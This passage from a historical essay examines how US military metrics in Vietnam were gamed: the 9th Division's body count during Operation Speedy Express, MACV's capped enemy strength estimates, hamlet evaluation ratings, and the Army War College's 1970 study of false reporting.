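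The first written sign of trouble was Ewell's confidential debriefing report of September 1969. It said the division had stressed the selective use of firepower, but that the countryside looked like the battlefields of Verdun where this had not been done or was not feasible. Copies went to Westmoreland's office. In December the news agency United Press International quoted advisers who accused the division of driving up its body count by killing civilians. Ewell told Abrams the story was malicious innuendo. A Vietcong document from the same month said the division had killed 3,000 people, mostly old people, women and children. Turse writes that American officials almost certainly took it for propaganda. The Vietcong did have an obvious interest in reporting a high number.

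An adviser named Louis Janowski put the charge in statistical terms in his 1970 end-of-tour report. He had flown on missions in the delta with a helicopter programme called Phantom, and had evacuated many wounded old people and children. He concluded that if 8 percent of an area's people were Vietcong, about 8 percent of the people killed there were Vietcong too. He had no count to support this estimate, which came from experience, but if he was right, the crews were no better than chance at picking out Vietcong.

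### The Concerned Sergeant's letters

In May 1970 the sergeant's first letter, ten pages long, reached Westmoreland, by then the Army's chief of staff. The sergeant estimated that the four battalions of his brigade killed 1,200 to 1,500 people a month. If only a tenth of those killings were murders, he wrote, that made 120 to 150 a month, or "a My Lay each month for over a year". He insisted the true share was much higher.

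The sergeant's totals were probably too high. The whole division's official body count during Speedy Express averaged about 1,800 a month, so by his figures his brigade alone would have produced at least two-thirds of it. He also credited the brigade's snipers with 600 kills a month. The division's Adelbert Waldron, the highest-scoring American sniper ever according to HistoryNet, had 109 confirmed kills, a number the brigade would have passed every six days at that rate. But the sergeant had discounted his figures by 90 percent to allow for errors of this kind, and his general charge did not depend on them. He added that he knew of nobody who had directly ordered troops to shoot civilians, but he thought the pressure for a big body count had the same result as an order.

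Kenley Webster, the Army's acting general counsel, read the letter at the request of Army Secretary Stanley Resor. He found it forceful and sincere, and asked an experienced Vietnam veteran to review it anonymously. The reviewer wrote that body counts could make or destroy an officer's career. If commanders also tied rest periods, leave and decorations to the count, the pressure to kill indiscriminately, or at least to report every dead Vietnamese as an enemy, would seem "practically irresistible". The reviewer was judging the incentives and had not investigated any particular killing. In June 1970, the month the Army War College completed its study of the officer corps, Webster sent the review to Resor and advised him to talk to Westmoreland and Abrams. Resor discussed the letter with Abrams, but the Army opened no investigation.

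The sergeant wrote to two other generals in 1971. He said he had not gone to the press because he feared publicity would get the Army into more trouble. By that spring, others were speaking publicly. West Point graduates told the Dellums hearings about Ewell's "body count mania", and a former adviser, Jeffrey Record, described in the *Washington Monthly* how gunships had killed a herd of water buffalo and the boys tending it, and how the boys were added to the body count. Robert Komer, the former head of pacification, told Vann that Record's article rang "all too true" and asked for his opinion. Vann replied that angry advisers had documented hundreds of horrible examples.

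In August 1971 the Army's Criminal Investigation Division tried to identify the sergeant. According to an Army memo that Turse found, the purpose was to stop his complaints from reaching Congressman Dellums. In September Westmoreland's office told the investigators to find him and assure him that the Army was beginning to look into his allegations. Within days they had tentatively identified him as George Lewis, who had received a Purple Heart with the division. But a civilian under secretary, Thaddeus Beal, advised Westmoreland that the Army could properly disregard anonymous letters. At a meeting late that month, officials ended the investigation. Turse found no record that anyone contacted Lewis, who died in 2004.

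Soldiers knew about the problem by early 1969, and the Army had a clear record of it from June 1970. It took the Army little more than a year to get from the first of the four stages of noticing to the second, and it stopped before the third. Beal's reason for disregarding the letters was also weak, because the investigators had a name by then. Meanwhile, Hunt, whom the sergeant had accused by name, was leading the Army's investigation of the colonel whose brigade had carried out the My Lai massacre.

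Most of what the public knows about the letters comes from Turse, whose handling of evidence has serious critics. In *Misrepresenting Atrocities*, Kulik and Zinoman (2014) accuse him of using evidence selectively and generalising from it in his later book on the war, and argue that historians have to establish war crimes case by case. Turse's account of Speedy Express depends less on his judgment than his claims about the whole war do, because MACV published the central figures and Buckley reached much the same conclusion in 1972 without having seen the letters.

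### What the public learned, and when

Alex Shimkin, who worked for Buckley at *Newsweek*, found the discrepancy in 1971 while reading documents that MACV had issued. Anyone at headquarters could have calculated the ratio, since both numbers were available there. When Buckley asked MACV about the numbers that November, it confirmed the ratio but said it could not substantiate the claim that many of the dead were civilians, and argued that many of them had been unarmed guerrillas.

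*Newsweek* held the story for months and cut it from about 4,700 words to 1,800. Its editor told Buckley that another report on civilian deaths, so soon after My Lai, would be a gratuitous attack on the Nixon administration. The shortened version appeared in the issue of 19 June 1972, without Ewell's name. News agencies had picked it up a week earlier, and NZPA-Reuter's *MEKONG TOLL* led with the claim that American firepower had killed as many as 5,000 non-combatants, a number that came from one unnamed American official. In July Komer attacked the article in a letter to the magazine, without mentioning what he had written privately to Vann the year before.

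The Army's inspector general also examined the operation in 1972. He wrote that nobody could determine the precise number of civilian casualties, but that "a fairly solid case" could be made for a figure between 5,000 and 7,000. The public learned of this estimate only in 2008, when Turse and Nelson revealed it, according to HeraldNet's obituary of Ewell, *Controversial Vietnam general urged body counts* (2009).

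The inspector general estimated civilian "casualties", which in military usage normally includes the wounded, though later writers often treat his estimate as a number of deaths. If he did mean deaths, and all of those civilians were in the body count, between 46 and 64 percent of the count was civilian. If he meant both dead and wounded, and two people were wounded for each one killed, the dead would number between about 1,700 and 2,300. The ratio of bodies to captured weapons does not show which he meant. Removing 5,000 civilians from the count still leaves about eight dead for each captured weapon, so lost rifles, unarmed guerrillas or invented bodies must account for some of the gap on either reading.

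Army records indicate that no one from the division faced a court martial for killing civilians during Speedy Express. After moving to II Field Force, Ewell took notice of the killing of civilians and issued an order that he would not tolerate it, according to Nelson's finding cited by HeraldNet, but the order left the body count in place.

When Ewell retired in 1973, the Army's chief of staff invited him to work with Hunt on an account of their methods to help the Army develop future operations. They published *Sharpening the Combat Edge* the next year. Near the end of the book, they deny that they were "obsessed with body count" and maintain that their methods made the war less brutal. Turse notes that the book praises night helicopter operations and the aggressive use of snipers but never mentions Speedy Express by name.

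Hunt held to this position for decades. In 2006 he told Nelson and Turse that the division had done its best to protect civilians and had not fired artillery near villages. He found it "unbelievable" that soldiers would shoot innocent people just to increase a body count. Gard, who commanded that artillery, said nobody had ever told him of any restriction on firing in or near villages. Reviewers disagree about whether Hunt's 2010 book about the division deals with the missing weapons. HistoryNet credits him with addressing the problem directly, while SpeedReaders' *The 9th Infantry Division in Vietnam* finds no answer in the book. The 1974 book still has military readers, and in February 2023 a Canadian Army website republished Ewell and Hunt's account of how to use analysis in combat.

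## Enemy strength estimates and hamlet ratings

MACV had few ways of checking a body count sent in by a division in the field. But MACV's own intelligence staff in Saigon estimated the enemy's strength, and analysts elsewhere in the US government could examine much of the same evidence. From 1967 MACV also received monthly grades for how firmly the South Vietnamese government controlled the country's hamlets, the small settlements that made up its villages. Anyone who doubted a grade could in principle go and look at the hamlet. Moïse thinks these grades were probably more realistic than either the body count or the strength estimates, although officers gamed them too.

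### The State Department reads the Pentagon's figures

The State Department memorandum that infuriated McNamara in October 1963 began with Roger Hilsman, the assistant secretary of state for the Far East, who suspected that the military was claiming progress where there was none. He asked Louis Sarris, the South Vietnam analyst in the State Department's intelligence bureau, to compare the military's own reports from before and after that summer's political crisis, when President Ngo Dinh Diem tried to repress the country's Buddhists. According to Prados's *State Department Intelligence in the Vietnam War*, Sarris found that enemy attacks had increased since July, while the numbers of prisoners, defectors and captured weapons had fallen.

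The memorandum, dated 22 October, concluded that the government's military position might have slipped by six months to a year. Its abstract, reprinted in the State Department's *Editorial Note*, called the statistics "neither thoroughly trustworthy nor entirely satisfactory". An intelligence estimate the following February noted that Diem's government had doctored its figures. If officials did this to make the war look better, the true trend was probably no better than the one Sarris found.

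The Joint Chiefs of Staff sent McNamara a long complaint about civilian analysts straying into military subjects. McNamara forwarded it to Rusk with a short note saying that "the matter will die" if Rusk would tell him that the State Department did not issue military appraisals without seeking the Defense Department's views. Rusk gave him that assurance in the same words. Thomas Hughes, the bureau's director at the time, recalls in *A Retrospective Preface Thirty-five Years Later* that McNamara and the Joint Chiefs recommended reprimanding the bureau, if not firing people. McNamara's note was milder than that, but it would have given the department that produced the good news a say over any analysis that contradicted it.

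The restriction may not have had much effect. Prados writes that it had none in practice, because Rusk never enforced it and nobody complained about the bureau's later reports on military subjects, but Hughes says the bureau did consult the Pentagon from then on. Sarris was busy with political reporting for a long time afterwards, so the lack of further complaints is weak evidence for Prados's view. Lyndon Johnson apparently read the memorandum that December, soon after he became president.

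### Guerrillas who never changed in number

MACV kept a list of enemy units and their strengths, called an order of battle. In 1962 it listed about 20,000 troops, and MACV guessed that there were at least 100,000 guerrillas and militia in addition. General Paul Harkins, the first head of MACV, tried to keep upward revisions small. Westmoreland replaced him in June 1964, and a month later MACV raised its figures substantially. The American ambassador explained that the new total included units whose existence analysts had suspected for years. A new commander could easily accept such a correction because he was not responsible for the old figures.

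By January 1966 the estimate had four parts:

- 79,600 regular combat troops
- 16,911 support personnel, such as porters and medical staff
- 103,573 irregulars, meaning village guerrillas and part-time militia
- 39,175 political personnel, including Communist Party members and local administrators

Moïse considers MACV's figure for regular troops too low, but closer to reliable than any number it had issued before. The precise figures for irregulars and political personnel rested on almost no research. MACV raised its estimate of irregulars to 112,760 in May 1966 and left it unchanged until October 1967. The political figure also stayed the same over that period. If both figures had been right, the enemy would have had exactly as many irregulars and political personnel after 17 months of heavy fighting as before.

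MACV's analysts knew by early 1967 that these figures were much too low. In May their chief, Major General Joseph McChristian, was ready to roughly double the political figure and raise the count of guerrillas and militia by more than 50 percent. Those changes would have added about 39,000 political personnel and at least 56,000 guerrillas and militia, taking MACV's total from 292,000 to nearly 390,000. Westmoreland worried about how the press, Congress and the president would react, so he blocked the change and ordered his staff to reconsider.

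### How the total fell when its parts rose

By then McNamara, who had tried to restrain outside analysts in 1963, was asking the Central Intelligence Agency for regular estimates of enemy strength that MACV had not approved. In May 1967 the agency told the State Department that the true total was probably around 500,000. Sam Adams, its most persistent researcher on the subject, had put it at 600,000. The CIA's own published history of its work on Vietnam shows that the agency's formal estimators did not accept Adams's highest figures but agreed that MACV's were much too low.

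The agencies met several times that summer to settle on a number. MACV had already given the press a total of 297,000, but even the lowest estimates its analysts could argue for added up to well over 400,000. Brigadier General Phillip Davidson, who had replaced McChristian, told his officers he was sure headquarters would not accept more than the press figure. In July Colonel Gaines Hawkins, who ran the order-of-battle section, confided to George Allen of the CIA that he shared the agency's estimate of 500,000 but had to stay within 300,000. In September the CIA's George Carver led a delegation to Saigon and cabled home that Westmoreland had given instructions "tantamount to direct order" to keep the total under that ceiling.

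In August, Westmoreland and Abrams, then his deputy, had proposed leaving the militias out of the total. MACV's officers argued that part-time fighters were hard to define, poorly documented and of little importance to the enemy's war effort. These arguments had some merit, since a villager who occasionally stood guard was not equivalent to a regular soldier, and a headquarters might reasonably report the two separately. But MACV had counted such people for years and removed them only when an honest count would have sharply increased the total. Abrams gave a different reason in a message to Washington. He wrote that MACV had been "projecting an image of success" and that reporters would draw a gloomy conclusion from a higher number.

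Carver gave way on 14 September. The agencies agreed on a total of 249,000, with another 85,000 political personnel listed separately and no number for the militias. MACV therefore accepted more than twice as many political personnel as it used to report, but moved them out of the total. Adding them back gives 334,000, more than the published figure even without any militia.

In the next order-of-battle summary, in October, the figures for guerrillas and support personnel both rose significantly, yet total enemy strength fell from 295,840 to 235,852 because the summary no longer counted the militias or the political category. MACV publicly announced a decline of 43,000. The joint intelligence estimate of November 1967 put enemy strength at 208,000 at most, close to 100,000 below the previous year's estimate. The text explained that the categories had changed, but in the CIA history's judgment,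 caveats deep in the document could not offset a table of figures at the front.

A commander can game a total in this way without entering any false figures. Inspecting the figures would not have caught it, because the fault was in comparing two totals that measured different things. Using the same definition for both totals, either the old or the new, would have shown that the enemy's estimated strength had gone up.

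### Why the cross-check failed

The CIA had its own analysts and did not report to Westmoreland, so its estimate was a real cross-check. But its director, Richard Helms, wanted a single figure that every agency would sign, and he sent Carver to Saigon to get one. Participants disagreed about whether Helms ordered him to give in. Adams and Komer, then the head of pacification, said he had. Carver denied it, and Helms did not remember sending a cable with that order. Helms said in 1992 that it "didn't mean a damn" which figures the agencies agreed on. He was also in a bigger fight with the military over whether the bombing of North Vietnam was working. Because he required agreement, MACV could veto the estimate that was supposed to check its own.

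Carver kept defending the compromise, arguing that the enemy's failure to follow up the Tet Offensive showed it was weaker than others had claimed. R. Jack Smith, who headed the CIA's analysts, thought insisting on a higher figure would have been dishonest when the evidence was so soft. But Colonel Daniel Graham, who had defended MACV's number in Saigon, later told Allen that "of course" he had not believed it. Several of the most damaging remarks come from the recollections of Allen, who had been furious about the compromise. However, Carver's cable dates from the negotiations themselves, and McChristian and Hawkins both testified at the trial of Westmoreland's libel suit against CBS that the ceiling had been political, so the case does not depend on Allen.

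MACV corrected another error without a similar struggle. In late 1967 it discovered that its count of South Vietnamese combat deaths had left out soldiers who died of their wounds after reaching medical care. Including them raised the 1966 figure by 26 percent, from 9,469 to 11,953. The staff could find and fix a large undercount when the correction did not undermine the claim that the enemy was shrinking.

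The pressure for a low total also spread to the figures for regular troops, which had been the most reliable part of the estimate. In August 1967 Davidson told his officers that the figure for combat strength "must take a steady and significant downward trend", because he was convinced that this was the truth. Over the following months North Vietnam sent a massive surge of troops south for the Tet Offensive. MACV's figures for North Vietnamese regulars in South Vietnam at the end of January 1968, when the offensive began, went through three versions:

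- 55,744 in the order of battle for 31 January
- 77,800 in the revision made within a month
- 93,501 in the figure that MACV's officers had accepted by July

If the last figure is right, the first left out nearly 38,000 men, or 40 percent of the force. Some of that gap was ordinary delay, since analysts usually needed time to confirm that a new unit existed. Moïse also finds significant pressure from above, but nobody can say how much of the gap each caused. He thinks an honest count in January might have made officials take warnings of an offensive more seriously. The CIA history gives some reason to doubt this, because officials discounted the warnings they did receive, including one from the CIA's own station in Saigon. MACV made the first revision so quietly that it apparently did not tell even the White House.

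Errors in the body count came from the units, but in the case of enemy strength, headquarters stopped analysts from reporting a worse number. Westmoreland evaluated the analysts, while Washington and the public judged him by the same figure. MACV's analysts knew about the problem by early 1967 and the CIA put it in writing, so the case moved quickly through the first two stages of noticing. MACV then changed the measure in a way that hid the problem.

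### Six grades for a hamlet

The Hamlet Evaluation System graded hamlets on security and on social and economic conditions. In an A hamlet, the government had practically eliminated the Vietcong and was providing services such as health care and schooling. B and C hamlets were reasonably secure, though some Vietcong might remain. In a D hamlet, the Vietcong had a significant presence at night. In an E hamlet, they dominated at night, and government programmes had little effect even by day. The lowest grade, VC, meant the Vietcong were unambiguously in control. According to a *Glossary* of the system's terms, an American adviser in each district filled in the questionnaire for its hamlets.

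Moïse gives two reasons why the ratings came out too high. The more important was that Vietnamese and American officers could influence the grades in areas where they were responsible for progress, and they often made things look better than they were. The other was that the government might not recognise a community as a hamlet if the Vietcong controlled it completely, so nobody would count it as a Vietcong hamlet. The first report, for January 1967, covered 11,830 hamlets, and over the following months the Americans found hundreds more.

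| | A, B or C | D or E | VC | No grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 1967 | 4,700 | 3,250 | 3,880 | none given |
| January 1968 | 5,331 | 2,677 | 3,838 | 916 |
| May 1968 | 4,679 | 2,882 | 4,002 | 1,160 |
| January 1969 | 6,851 | 1,646 | 2,850 | 1,668 |
| January 1970 | 9,174 | 1,567 | 599 | none given |

The last column comes from hamlets listed as "Other", which Moïse thinks usually meant that nobody had evaluated them. In January 1969 the government held 60 percent of graded hamlets at C or better, but only 53 percent of all listed hamlets. If advisers tended to skip places that were too dangerous to visit, leaving those places out raised the percentage without anyone inflating a grade.

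The number of VC hamlets fell by 85 percent between January 1967 and January 1970, with more than two-thirds of the drop in 1969. Much of the decline was real. The enemy had suffered very heavy losses in 1968, and Moïse accepts that the government made huge gains in the countryside the following year. But the government was also following a policy of "fast-and-thin" pacification, which put superficial control of many hamlets ahead of firmer control of a few. Fewer than 4 percent of hamlets had reached grade A by January 1970. In some Vietcong areas almost the entire population had fled, mostly from American and South Vietnamese bombing and shelling, so the ratings could improve in places where the government had gained no support.

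The population figures are even harder to compare. People in hamlets graded C or better made up 70 percent of the population covered in January 1969 and 90 percent in early 1970. But the later figures included towns, and the population covered had grown from under 11 million to nearly 17 million. The government was generally stronger in the towns, so including them probably explains some of the rise in the percentage.

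### A new questionnaire and a computed score

The Pentagon also changed the system during these years. NARA's *Hamlet Evaluation System (HES) ASCII Rendered Files* lists a new series of data files, HES70, beginning in 1969 and another, HES71, beginning in 1971. The 1969 file in the original format has only about half as many records as the 1968 file, which suggests that the changeover began around the middle of the year. The January 1969 and January 1970 counts of VC hamlets may therefore come from different versions of the system, and the new questions could account for some of the steep fall between them.

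One of the programs listed in *Hamlet Evaluation System (HES)* has the name "Bayesian Score". Bayesian methods treat each answer as evidence and use it to update the probability that a hamlet belongs in a given grade. To take invented numbers, suppose that a hamlet is equally likely to be secure or contested, and that officials sleep at home in 80 percent of secure hamlets but only 20 percent of contested ones. If the adviser reports that they do sleep at home, the probability that the hamlet is secure becomes

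(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

When the grade is calculated this way, an adviser who wants a better one has to give false answers about particular facts, which another visitor could check. A generous overall opinion is much harder to disprove. The adviser would also have to guess which answers counted most. But neither obstacle would stop someone who was willing to answer every question favourably.

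RAND's *Item Analysis of the HES (Hamlet Evaluation System)* examined how the answers varied together and found that two underlying factors, security and development, accounted for about 95 percent of the variation that the items shared. The designers had set out to measure these two things, so the result is useful evidence that the questionnaire was coherent. It is little evidence about gaming, because an adviser who inflated every security item in his district would also produce answers that agreed with each other very well.

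### Why might the hamlet ratings have been better?

Moïse does not spell out why he trusts the hamlet ratings more than the other two measures. The best support for his view is that the ratings got worse when the war did. Between January and May 1968, after the Tet Offensive, the number of hamlets graded C or better fell by 652, which cancelled out all of the previous year's gain. By contrast, MACV's count of North Vietnamese regulars was far too low when they attacked.

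This evidence is limited because by May everyone knew that the enemy had overrun much of the countryside, so an adviser could lower a grade without seeming to have failed. The number of hamlets graded D, E or VC also rose by only 369 over the same months. An increase in ungraded hamlets matches most of the remaining 283, and an adviser who disliked giving bad news might have preferred to leave a hamlet ungraded.

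Auditing is a possible but poor explanation for the better ratings, because the audit came late. The Army Concept Team in Vietnam hired the Simulmatics Corporation to examine the system, and the company delivered *Hamlet Evaluation System Study* (Pool, Fowler and colleagues, 1968) on 1 May 1968. The Army team directed the work, so the audit was not fully independent, but it was a more deliberate examination than the body count usually received. By then, advisers had been grading hamlets for 15 months and had already lowered many grades after Tet. They may have been more careful because they expected somebody to check, but there is no direct evidence of that.

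Lower stakes do not explain it well either. Daddis lists population security among Westmoreland's goals in 1966, and Komer, who pressed hard for a low count of the enemy, ran the programme that the hamlet ratings measured. Moïse himself says that careers depended on the ratings. The stakes may still have been lower than for the body count, because Westmoreland put attrition first and officers in combat units competed over enemy dead. A proper test would compare how much promotions depended on reported hamlet grades for advisers and on body counts for battalion commanders.

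A likelier explanation is that a hamlet's grade carried over from one month to the next. A commander could invent 50 dead in March and 50 more in April because the two reports were not connected. An adviser who raised a hamlet from C to B got credit for it only once. To show more progress he had to raise the grade again, and the more inflated it became, the easier it was for a visitor or the next adviser to see that it was wrong. The next adviser also had an incentive to start with a low grade, for much the same reason that Westmoreland could accept a higher estimate of enemy strength in 1964.

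The estimate of enemy strength also carried over from month to month, but it was still badly wrong. One headquarters controlled that number, so a ceiling set by Westmoreland was enough to keep it low. The hamlet totals came from advisers all over the country, and anyone who wanted to manipulate them would have had to influence many people or change the definitions, as MACV did with the militias. This explanation fits the three Vietnam measures, but three cases from one war are not enough to establish it.

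Pacification slowed in 1970 and 1971 and reversed in 1972. By then the war was becoming more conventional, and American officials relied less on the ratings because they could follow the fighting on a map.

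## The US Army's 1970 study of its own reporting

By early 1970 analysts, advisers and reporters had questioned the Army's numbers, but the Army had never systematically asked its own officers about them. On 18 April Westmoreland, by then the Army's chief of staff, ordered the Army War College to examine the moral and professional climate of the officer corps. The *Study on Military Professionalism*, submitted on 30 June, is the clearest case of an army finding gaming in its own reporting.

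In his letter, Westmoreland cited "several unfavorable events" without naming them and said he did not believe the Army was in a moral crisis. He almost certainly had My Lai in mind. On 17 March the Army had announced the findings of its inquiry into the massacre and charges against fourteen officers, according to *My Lai and Military Justice*. Murry, in *The On-Going Battle for the Soul of the Army*, writes that Lieutenant General Ray Peers, who led the inquiry, then sent Westmoreland a private letter saying the Army had lost its ethical compass, and that this letter prompted the study. The Concerned Sergeant's first letter reached Westmoreland in May, while the college was collecting its evidence. By July he had two independent accounts of body-count pressure, one of them from officers he had asked.

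### Asking officers away from their units

The study group drew mainly on 415 questionnaires, about two-thirds of them from lieutenant colonels and colonels, and on 25 discussions with some 250 officers, most of them captains and majors. Four teams, each with one student and one faculty member from the War College, held the discussions at Army schools over five days in May. Each discussion lasted about two hours. The group chose schools because students there had no unit to protect and could speak more freely than officers with a command. It also promised them anonymity.

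The group examined the questionnaire scores, the written answers and the teams' accounts separately before combining them. It debriefed each team before the teams could compare notes, and all four reported much the same complaints. Their agreement is useful evidence, but the teams were not fully independent. Before they set out, they had a worksheet listing ten suspected problems, one of which was that indicators such as the body count "tempt officers to cheat". The questionnaire also steered respondents a little, because it listed 35 of an officer's tasks, several involving reports and records, and asked them to explain the three or four where practice fell most seriously short.

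The study group acknowledged that its sample did not represent the whole officer corps. Well-educated officers were overrepresented, as were those the Army had already selected for its staff college or the War College. Most of the officers in the sample were doing well under the system they described, which makes their criticism harder to dismiss as resentment over their own failure. But the group warned that complaints about superiors can be convenient excuses for personal shortcomings.

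A more serious limitation is that the study did not check any reports against the facts. It established what officers believed about reporting and gave many examples, but it could not estimate what share of reports were false.

### What officers of different ranks saw

The study group concluded that inaccurate reporting was "rampant throughout the Army" and that officers at every sampled rank from first lieutenant to brigadier general perceived it. It found that reported results differed from real ones for aircraft readiness, body counts, the number of soldiers absent without leave and maintenance inspection scores. In the written answers, the judges counted 189 complaints about distorted reporting, more than about anything else. Selfish or ambitious behaviour came second, with 166.

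One of the widest gaps between ideal and practice was in efficiency reports, the evaluations of officers that their superiors wrote and promotion boards relied on. Respondents scored this gap at 3.2 on a scale from 1 (none) to 5 (great). Some young officers said they had been made to raise the ratings they gave, on the grounds that everybody in the unit was a winner and nobody could score below 98 out of 100. When almost everyone has a near-perfect rating, a single honest rating can end a career, so officers have a strong reason to hide any mistake that might lead to one.

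Senior officers saw less of a problem than junior officers did. Asked how far the Army's actual standards differed from its ideals, 40 percent of lieutenants and captains chose "considerable" or "great". So did 29 percent of majors, 18 percent of lieutenant colonels and 17 percent of colonels and above. The link with rank was real but weak, with a correlation of −0.21, so rank accounted for about 4 percent of the variation in the answers.

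Senior officers may have seen less of the problem because their subordinates kept bad news from them, the explanation the study group stressed. They may also have been defending a system they had helped build, or junior officers may have misjudged decisions they only partly understood. Senior officers were not entirely unaware of the problem, since most of the generals who answered Kinnard's survey four years later said that body counts were often inflated.

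Junior officers gave their own ranks the worst score for living up to the Army's ideals, 3.5, and gave generals the best, 2.3, but in their written comments they mostly blamed their seniors. According to the study group, a lieutenant might write a false report, but he did so to meet a demand that a more senior officer had made or tolerated. Counting dishonest acts by rank would therefore put most of the blame on the people with the least power to change the system.

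### Quotas, recounts and spare rifles

In an annex to the study, young combat officers recently back from Vietnam said that commanders had given them quotas for enemy dead, or had told them their count for the day was inadequate and sent them back to do it again. One officer nearly got into a fist fight with an adviser to the South Vietnamese army over an arm as they sorted through pieces of bodies, because whoever got it would get the credit. He said it made him sick to his stomach. Others worried that the president was making decisions on totally invalid information.

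These commanders ordered a recount when the body count was too low, but nobody in the annex describes a recount of enemy dead because the number seemed too high. For soldiers absent without leave, a low number looked good, so the pressure was to report fewer. A captain said that his superiors would not accept a correct report and ordered a recount. Recounts are normally a way to catch errors, but when used like this they can correct only the errors that make a commander look bad.

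One team also heard that, since the exposure of My Lai, some units had begun keeping a few captured AK-47 rifles from one fight to place with any unarmed bodies after the next, in case a reporter accused them of shooting civilians. This would defeat the Concerned Sergeant's recommended check of looking for dead men with weapons. It would do less to disguise a division's overall ratio of dead to captured weapons, because planting a rifle does not add to the number captured.

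The pacification reports suffered from haste as well as pressure. Officers said they had been told to survey about 96 units in roughly two weeks, or nearly seven a day. At that pace, even an adviser who wanted to be honest would have had to guess some of the answers.

Officers described similar practices outside Vietnam. One major general announced that there would be no more soldiers absent without leave, so his subordinates recorded missing men as on leave. Other officers believed the Army's command for the continental United States accepted eight absences per 1,000 soldiers, and said units avoided reporting more. A major recalled that as a captain he had refused an order to falsify his company's readiness report. His next efficiency report called him "dogmatic" and said he did not know when to stop arguing.

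When one team suggested that a commander might exaggerate his unit's readiness for the good of the unit, the officers in the discussion rejected the idea at once. They said he did it for his own efficiency report.

Another group proposed simple tests for senior officers who doubted what it said. The officers could try to fly in every aircraft in the 85 percent that a report listed as available that day. They could count the men coming out of the mess hall and compare the total with the number on paper, or inspect a unit's chemical-defence equipment three months after it had passed its formal inspection. A colonel could have carried out any of these cross-checks in a morning.

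### How good news led to more reports

The study group presented its explanation as a cycle, and called it only a possible one because causes and effects were so hard to separate. In outline, it works like this:

1. An officer who wants early promotion needs a perfect record, so he reports only good news.
2. His superiors do not learn how the unit is really doing.
3. They demand immediate perfection, known in the Army as "zero defects", because they don't know what is realistic.
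4. To get it, they take more decisions themselves and require more detailed status reports.
5. Commanders spend so much time on these demands that they have little left to get to know their men, and judge by statistics instead.
6. The statistics capture mostly short-term results, so officers concentrate on those, and the ones with the best figures win promotion.

False absence reports can keep an unrealistic limit in place. Suppose ten units each have 15 absentees per 1,000 soldiers, and headquarters will accept eight. (Only the limit of eight is real; the other figures are invented.) Nine commanders report eight and the tenth reports 15. Headquarters sees an average of 8.7 and a limit that nine of the ten commanders appear to meet. It has no reason to relax the limit, and the only honest commander looks like the worst.

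Short tours made the cycle worse. Officers told the teams that some battalion commanders in Vietnam did not care if they left their units in a shambles. A superior who was new to his job often lacked the experience to recognise a false report. One officer asked why the Army judged battalion commanders by the body count and had no "hearts and minds" count.

The study group called statistics legitimate management tools that people misused. It also rejected the idea that the problem came from outside the Army. Many officers disagreed. In written answers, officers blamed the permissiveness of American society 55 times and the Army's habit of requiring expertise in too many fields 25 times. The group still judged the second cause more important, so readers have to rely partly on its judgment. But it had a good argument, because young officers were the most exposed to social change and yet were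 the most upset by dishonesty.

### Why the problem would not correct itself

The study group thought the climate would outlast the war, because the Army's future leaders would be the men who had done best under the existing rules and they would have little reason to change them. Idealistic young officers would leave, and people who could tolerate false reports would replace them. An officer who insisted on honesty would lose out on promotions and never reach a rank from which he could change anything.

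The best evidence for the claim about which officers left came from West Point's research office, which had interviewed ten graduates who were resigning. Their first complaint was that colonels and lieutenant colonels in command had to abandon their scruples, and lie and cheat if necessary, to remain successful. But the sample was small, and without interviews of similar officers who stayed, nobody could tell whether the two groups differed in honesty or in something else.

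If the argument was right, ordering officers to tell the truth would achieve very little. "Admonition is not enough," the study group wrote. It wanted the Army's top leaders to change what officers were rewarded for, and it made 31 recommendations, sorted by urgency.

It proposed that Army headquarters promptly begin selecting battalion and brigade commanders and keep them in place for a fixed minimum tour. A commander who stayed longer would have time to recover from an honest mistake and would have to deal with the results of any shortcuts. The group also wanted to stop requiring combat officers to command at both battalion and brigade level to advance quickly, since this kept men moving through commands to get their "tickets punched". Other urgent proposals included an officer's creed and immediate discipline for ethical violations. Officers felt that the Army was quicker to punish a man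 for driving five miles an hour over the speed limit than for obviously lying about absences.

The study group suggested trying peer ratings, in which headquarters would write to officers and ask about people they had served with. A captain had described a battalion commander whose real mission was getting promoted, and the group noted that such a man often fools his boss but rarely his peers or subordinates. The group also wanted students at the staff college and the War College to comment anonymously on candidates for brigadier general. It recognised that this could become a popularity contest but thought the benefits might outweigh the risk. Peer ratings would have been a check on the efficiency report because the people giving them did not depend on the officer's results.

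The proposals that dealt most directly with proxy measures were in the least urgent category, for further study. They included ending statistical competition between units wherever possible, for example over sales of savings bonds, and replacing numerical inspection scores with a simple pass or fail. Pass-fail grading removes any reason to turn a 95 into a 98. However, it gives a unit just below the line a stronger reason to cheat. In the study's own evidence, units changed their records to get under the limit of eight absences per 1,000, which worked as a pass mark.

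None of the 31 recommendations called for independent checks on whether reports were true, although officers had told the teams how such checks could be done. The study group relied on experienced superiors to recognise a false report. The cycle it described suggests that this was optimistic, because those superiors also needed good figures to send to the next headquarters.

### What the Army did with the study

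The study's first recommendation was to send its findings to the Army's key generals and teach the findings in Army schools. Instead, Murry writes, Westmoreland put the study on "close hold" after he was briefed, because he believed the Army had already suffered too much from scandals such as My Lai. The report also carried a "For Official Use Only" marking, which restricted public access until the Army cancelled it on 30 June 1973, exactly three years after the study was finished. The close hold also kept the findings from the officers who had supplied them. Murry does not say how many people read the study in those years, and his essay is openly hostile to Westmoreland.

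Major General John Cushman later used the study at the staff college at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, where he held student symposiums on officers' responsibilities. Fifteen generals attended the first, and Peers was one of the speakers. When an officer described dishonest demands from superiors and dishonest reports sent back up to them, a general said he had never tolerated such things in his division, and the officer replied that he was in that division.

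Some of the generals complained to Abrams, who was now chief of staff. He visited the college a month later and told the students that "you want to do your very best not to force people to lie". He told Cushman that he had no problem with the students. But Abrams was dying, and DePuy, who now ran the Army's training command, ended the symposiums. DePuy said he was not interested in what made lieutenant colonels unhappy, and thought that the Army had only enough time and money to learn how to fight. That was a serious argument after Vietnam, although a commander who receives false readiness reports cannot know how well his units have learned.

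During the 1970s the Army began selecting battalion and brigade commanders through central boards, much as the study had recommended. This changed who received a command, but it did not by itself change the figures that commanders had to report. In a dissertation on the Army's recovery in the two decades after Vietnam, Swinney (2019) argues that the recovery was fundamentally a change in the Army's culture and its ideas of professionalism. If so, the Army did eventually take up the subject that Westmoreland had given the War College, but researchers at the War College were still documenting false reporting in 2015.

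## Readiness ratings and compliance reports

False reporting also happened outside combat. A battalion at its home base has no enemy dead to count, but its commander still has to report how ready it is to fight and confirm that its soldiers have completed their required training.

### Where judgment enters a readiness rating

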